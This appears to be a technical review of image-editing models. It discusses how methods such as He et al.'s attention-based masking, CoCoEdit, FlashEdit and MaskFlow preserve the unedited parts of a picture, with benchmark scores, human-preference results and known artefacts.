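Preservation improved on the pixel measure but not in the judge's scores. The judge may have missed a real gain. But the pixel measure also improves when the edited image lines up better with the original, so the trained editor could just have shifted the frame less, a difference that wouldn't matter to a person or a judge.

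Ten people each judged the same 60 examples without knowing which editor had produced which picture. They chose the better edit overall, so ARRO could win by carrying out more of the request. The editor it was compared with was also weak, scoring below the untrained FLUX.1 Kontext on EditScore. Chen and colleagues report no human comparison between ARRO and the untrained model.

A second comparison tested another editor, OmniGen2, before and after training with ARRO. People preferred the trained version in 53.5% of choices and the untrained version in 28.7%, or 65% to 35% without ties. Even if all ten people had always agreed, which would reduce the effective sample to about 49 untied pairs, the standard error would be about 7 points. The preference for the trained editor is therefore probably real, but here too people judged the whole edit.

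### Preservation by construction

A mask can keep a wall from changing without relying on a judge to detect changes. He et al. built a masking method that needs no additional training and works inside an existing editor.

1. It uses the editor's attention to find the image tokens most closely related to the relevant words of the instruction.
2. It averages the features of these tokens and, separately, those of all the others. It then assigns every token to the nearer average, which gives a cleaner outline.
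3. It takes the outline from the new picture if the request adds an object, from the source if the request removes one, and from both for a replacement.
4. At three of the 28 denoising steps, it overwrites the tokens outside the outline with source tokens, mixed with the amount of noise appropriate to that step.

With M equal to 1 inside the outline and 0 outside, and σ for the share of noise, the last step is

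token = M × new token + (1 − M) × (σ × noise + (1 − σ) × source token)

On EdiVal-Bench, the consistency score of Qwen-Image-Edit rose from 90.1 to 94.4 and that of Step1X-Edit from 94.0 to 94.8. Instruction following also improved slightly, from 70.8 to 71.2 for Qwen-Image-Edit and from 59.1 to 60.8 for Step1X-Edit. A rival method called GRAG, which adjusts the editor's attention, raised Qwen-Image-Edit's consistency to 93.3 but lowered its instruction following to 67.3.

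These averages include a drop in instruction following on replacements, from 87.0 to 85.2 with He and colleagues' method, although instruction following improved on additions and removals. Preservation also remains incomplete, because the last intervention comes at step 15 and the editor can alter the protected tokens again in later steps.

The method also creates artefacts. Sometimes, when Qwen-Image-Edit changes the viewpoint of the whole scene, the overwritten background stays partly in its old position while the edited object follows the new viewpoint. The result looks like two photographs stitched together. Overwriting tokens late in the process causes visible mismatches along the object's border.

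Shadows and reflections pose a different problem, which He and colleagues did not test separately. Their method keeps only the largest connected part of the outline and widens it moderately. If a user asks to remove a person whose reflection appears in a window across the room, the reflection would fall outside the outline, and the method would help preserve it. The consistency score could reward leaving the reflection in, because it compares the background with the source.

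*H3Remover* (2026), a method for removing objects from videos, exempts such areas from its preservation reward. A separate network estimates from the source video which areas the object affects, for example with its shadow. The reward then penalises colour differences only outside the object and those areas. Because the exempt areas depend only on the source, a candidate can't avoid the penalty by spreading its changes. The approach suits removal, where the shadow is already visible, but a source picture doesn't show where the light from a newly added lamp would fall.

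Masks have similar uses in training image editors. *CoCoEdit* (2026) adds PSNR and SSIM outside the edit mask to a VLM's score, because VLMs are often poor at judging fine changes. Since one score for a whole picture doesn't show where the errors are, the method also trains the editor directly to keep the unedited region close to the source. *Edit-GRPO* combines pixel error, SSIM and LPIPS, also measured outside the mask. Both rewards can detect a tint that a VLM would miss, but they also penalise correct shadows outside the mask and slight shifts of the frame.

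*FlashEdit* (2025) observes that many methods visibly change the picture outside the mask, even when the mask is precise, because every token can influence every other through attention. It blocks this leak by storing the attention data of the protected area. *Does FLUX Already Know How to Perform Physically Plausible Image Composition?* (2025) reports that copying source content back avoids the leak but often leaves a seam. To address this, it blends along a wider outline derived from the editor's attention and switches to the user's mask only in the later steps. *MaskFlow* (2026) blurs the edge of the mask and adjusts the content there until it passes smoothly from the edit to the source. This hides the seam, but a narrow band around the edit no longer matches the source exactly.

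Copying can't prevent unrequested changes inside the mask. If a user adds glasses and the editor also changes the colour of the eyes behind them, only a judge or a reward can discourage the change. When a request affects the whole picture, such as changing a street scene to winter, the mask covers everything, and only the editor's training can keep the house numbers and faces as they were.
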